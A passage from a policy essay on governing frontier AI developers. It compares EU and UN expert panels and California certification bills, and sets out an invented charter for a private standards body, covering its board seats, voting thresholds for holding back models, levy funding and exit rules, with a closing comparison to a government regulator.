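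None of the three bodies can block a model. The scientific panel can alert the Commission's AI Office to a serious risk, and the Commission then decides what to do. If the panel misses a danger or can't agree about it, the Commission may still act, so deadlock among the experts doesn't automatically help the developer. The main weakness is that the bodies depend heavily on the Commission, which selects the experts, appoints most of the forum's members and provides much of the staff. But the Commission can't abolish the bodies on its own, because they exist under EU law.

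The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve for three years. The resolution that created it allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, so no single country or company can fill the panel. The panel only writes reports, so a deadlock would make them vaguer but wouldn't change anyone's legal position. Members' conflicts of interest still matter because governments may rely on the reports.

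In the version of California's SB 813 introduced in 2025, the state attorney general could approve private organisations to certify AI models, and a certificate would give the developer a defence in some lawsuits over injuries or damage to property. An early version of another California measure, AB 1405, would have made AI auditors enrol with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct.

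Because a certificate gives developers a defence in court, they have a strong reason to seek one even though it is voluntary. But if several organisations offer certificates, developers will tend to choose the one that is easiest to satisfy. Certifiers would then have a reason to be lenient, much like auditors whose clients can replace them. The state would have to watch for this, perhaps by comparing how often the models each certifier approves later cause harm.

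### A charter for rivals and outsiders

The following charter is for an invented body that would set testing rules for every frontier developer and could hold back individual models. It uses many of Thomas's ideas but differs from his design where one of his rules would let a bloc of members cause deadlock.

| Choice | Rule in the charter |
|---|---|
| Board | Seven independent members and four from industry |
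| Industry seats | Large developers elect two, smaller ones elect one, and developers of open models elect one |
| Terms | Seven years for independent members, with one seat changing each year. Two years for industry members |
| General rules | Six votes to tighten a rule, seven to loosen it |
| Individual models | Only the independent members vote |
| Missed deadlines | A public supervisor can impose its own rule |
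| Staff | A director hires them, and they publish their test results on a fixed date |
| Money | A levy on computing power, within limits set by law |
| Leaving | Impossible while a company offers frontier models |

The four industry members bring knowledge that outsiders lack, but they can't win a vote on their own. Developers elect these members rather than each having a seat, which Thomas argues would make the board too large and help individual companies push for rules that mainly hurt their rivals. Industry members serve short terms because a leading developer can lose its position within two years.

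Independent members could not have worked for, advised or owned shares in a developer or one of its large investors during the previous three years. This would exclude some of the best experts, who could still join the staff or give evidence. Independent members would serve a single, non-renewable term. The board could dismiss a member only for reasons listed in the charter, and only with eight votes, so at least four independent members would have to agree.

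Thomas wants every new independent member to win a majority among the industry members and a majority among the sitting independents. That would make it harder for either side to fill the board with allies. But with four industry members, a majority is three, so any two could block every candidate and let the independent seats empty one by one. In this charter, the industry members could reject two candidates for a seat, and the supervisor would choose between those two if the board hadn't approved a third within 90 days. The outgoing member would stay until then.

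General rules need different thresholds for tightening and loosening because the two carry different risks. If every change took seven votes, the four industry members and one independent could block any tightening. If tightening takes six votes, they need two independents to block it. Loosening a rule takes seven votes, so the industry members must persuade three independents instead of two. In the terms of the earlier examples, the gridlock interval runs only from the sixth member's preferred position to the seventh's.

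The staff would review each of these rules every year, and the board would have to vote on the staff's proposals. The rules would not expire, because opponents could loosen an expiring rule by waiting. The supervisor could also ask the board for a rule by a certain date and write one itself if the board failed to act. Thomas expects this threat to keep the board working, since companies would rather help draft a rule than accept one from officials.

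### Votes on individual models

Industry members should not vote on a particular model, because each of them either made it or competes with it. They could question the staff's evidence before the seven independent members decide.

The developer could release most frontier models on day 30 unless three independents voted to hold. The hold would last 30 days, and extending it would take four votes. If the staff found that a model exceeded a danger limit agreed in advance, such as giving serious help with a biological weapon, the developer could release it only after five of the seven approved.

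When all seven members vote, these two rules have the same effect at the first vote, because three members can stop a release under either. The rules differ when members are absent. Suppose each member judges a model correctly 80% of the time, as in the earlier examples, and two are absent.

| Rule, with five of seven members voting | Dangerous models held | Safe models held |
|---|---|---|
| Release unless three vote to hold | 94.2% | 5.8% |
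| No release unless five approve | 99.97% | 67.2% |

With two members missing, the second rule is very safe but holds back two-thirds of the safe models. The charter would therefore need to provide for at least two reserve members, chosen the same way as the others, to replace anyone who is ill or has to withdraw. Otherwise a developer's opponents could delay its model by finding conflicts of interest for two of the voters.

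### Staff, money and leaving

The staff would test the most dangerous capabilities themselves and assign outside auditors to test the rest. Developers could lend experts to help write technical rules but not to test models. Thomas also wants each developer's safety officers to form a committee that can report emerging risks straight to the board. Such a committee might have helped before the Hugging Face attack.

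Thomas would fund the body through a levy on companies that sell computing power, who would pass the cost on to their customers. If customers spent $200 billion a year on computing, a levy of 0.1% would raise $200 million. Developers couldn't withhold the money after an unwelcome decision, and fixed upper and lower limits would keep the body's budget from growing too large or shrinking too far. Some of the biggest sellers of computing power also develop AI, so the law would have to set the levy and rule out discounts negotiated case by case.

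Members of a voluntary body can leave, so the charter would need different terms until Congress acted. A developer might have to give 12 months' notice before leaving, obey any hold already in force and accept publication of its test results. It could also pay a deposit that it would lose if it released a model during a hold. The deposit would have to be large, because losing $100 million wouldn't stop a developer that expected to earn $500 million by releasing a month early.

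Closing the body should require the supervisor's consent and five independent votes, and any remaining money should go to a public testing agency instead of back to the developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a federal framework that would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. A similar expiry date could work here if the body's powers then passed to the supervisor. Companies that disliked the body would have less reason to let it lapse, because they would still face a regulator afterwards.

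### Would the charter protect today's leaders?

Rules can help large companies even when they apply equally to everyone. If the tests cost each developer $20 million a year, a company with $200 million in revenue spends 10% of it on them, while one with $20 billion spends 0.1%. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, raised this objection when Amodei called for binding rules in November. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he called the plan "regulatory capture" and said its fixed costs would be affordable for big developers but not for makers of small custom models.

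FINRA's history somewhat supports this worry. *Reforming FINRA*, a critique from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that FINRA's rules played a key role in the decline of small brokers. Small firms elect three of FINRA's governors, so reserved seats evidently don't remove the problem, although mergers and cheaper technology may also explain part of the decline.

Besides reserving seats, the charter could exempt developers below a certain level of capability. The supervisor would set that level, because the companies already inside have an interest in setting it to suit themselves. The levy could also pay for the tests, so that a new developer's bill wouldn't rise with the number of tests. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* also warns against locking the industry's present structure into law.

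The exemption can also miss dangerous models. Safety advocates point out that people can download smaller models and remove their safeguards. A limit based on a model's capabilities would handle this better than one based on the computing power used to train it. Google and Thomas would both start with a computing limit of 10²⁶ operations and later replace it with a capability test.

Foreign developers and governments would have even less influence than small American companies. Thomas would bind foreign companies to the rules without giving them votes, partly because their staff couldn't get clearance for secret tests. TechCentral objects that African countries would have no say in a body that decided which models reached their markets. The charter doesn't solve this. Agreements to recognise each other's tests would help countries that have testing centres, but few countries have them.

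### The case for a regulator

The charter is complicated largely because it tries to control companies that also sit on the board. A government regulator could consult these companies without giving them votes. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that people who might benefit from weak oversight shouldn't write the rules that bind them, and that standards should be mandatory and ultimately set by government. Amodei, whose company is helping to plan the voluntary authority, also wants the government to be able to block training or releases, because only a law can ensure that everyone complies.

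Thomas accepts that Congress could give a regulator high salaries, industry funding and quick procedures. He argues that it never has, though it has repeatedly given such advantages to private bodies under public supervision. He also argues that, after *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can probably dismiss a regulator's leaders at will but not a private body's board.

That protection is partial. A private body's rules can't bind companies without government approval, so a president who controls the supervisor could block the rules. The supervisor might also replace them with weaker ones, which is why Thomas wants public comment, court review and limits on what the supervisor can change. Neither design would stop a government from using other powers, such as the export controls that shut off Fable 5.

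The two sides also disagree about which danger is greater. A regulator is more exposed to a president who wants weak rules or favours one company, while a private body is more exposed to the companies that know it best. The charter's independent majority and public supervisor reduce both risks, but they also add people who can delay a decision.

Thomas's design needs Congress, because only legislation could make membership compulsory and give the rules legal force. Ya Libnan noted in early December that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slower pace. For now, the companies can build only a voluntary version, which a developer can leave if it dislikes a decision.
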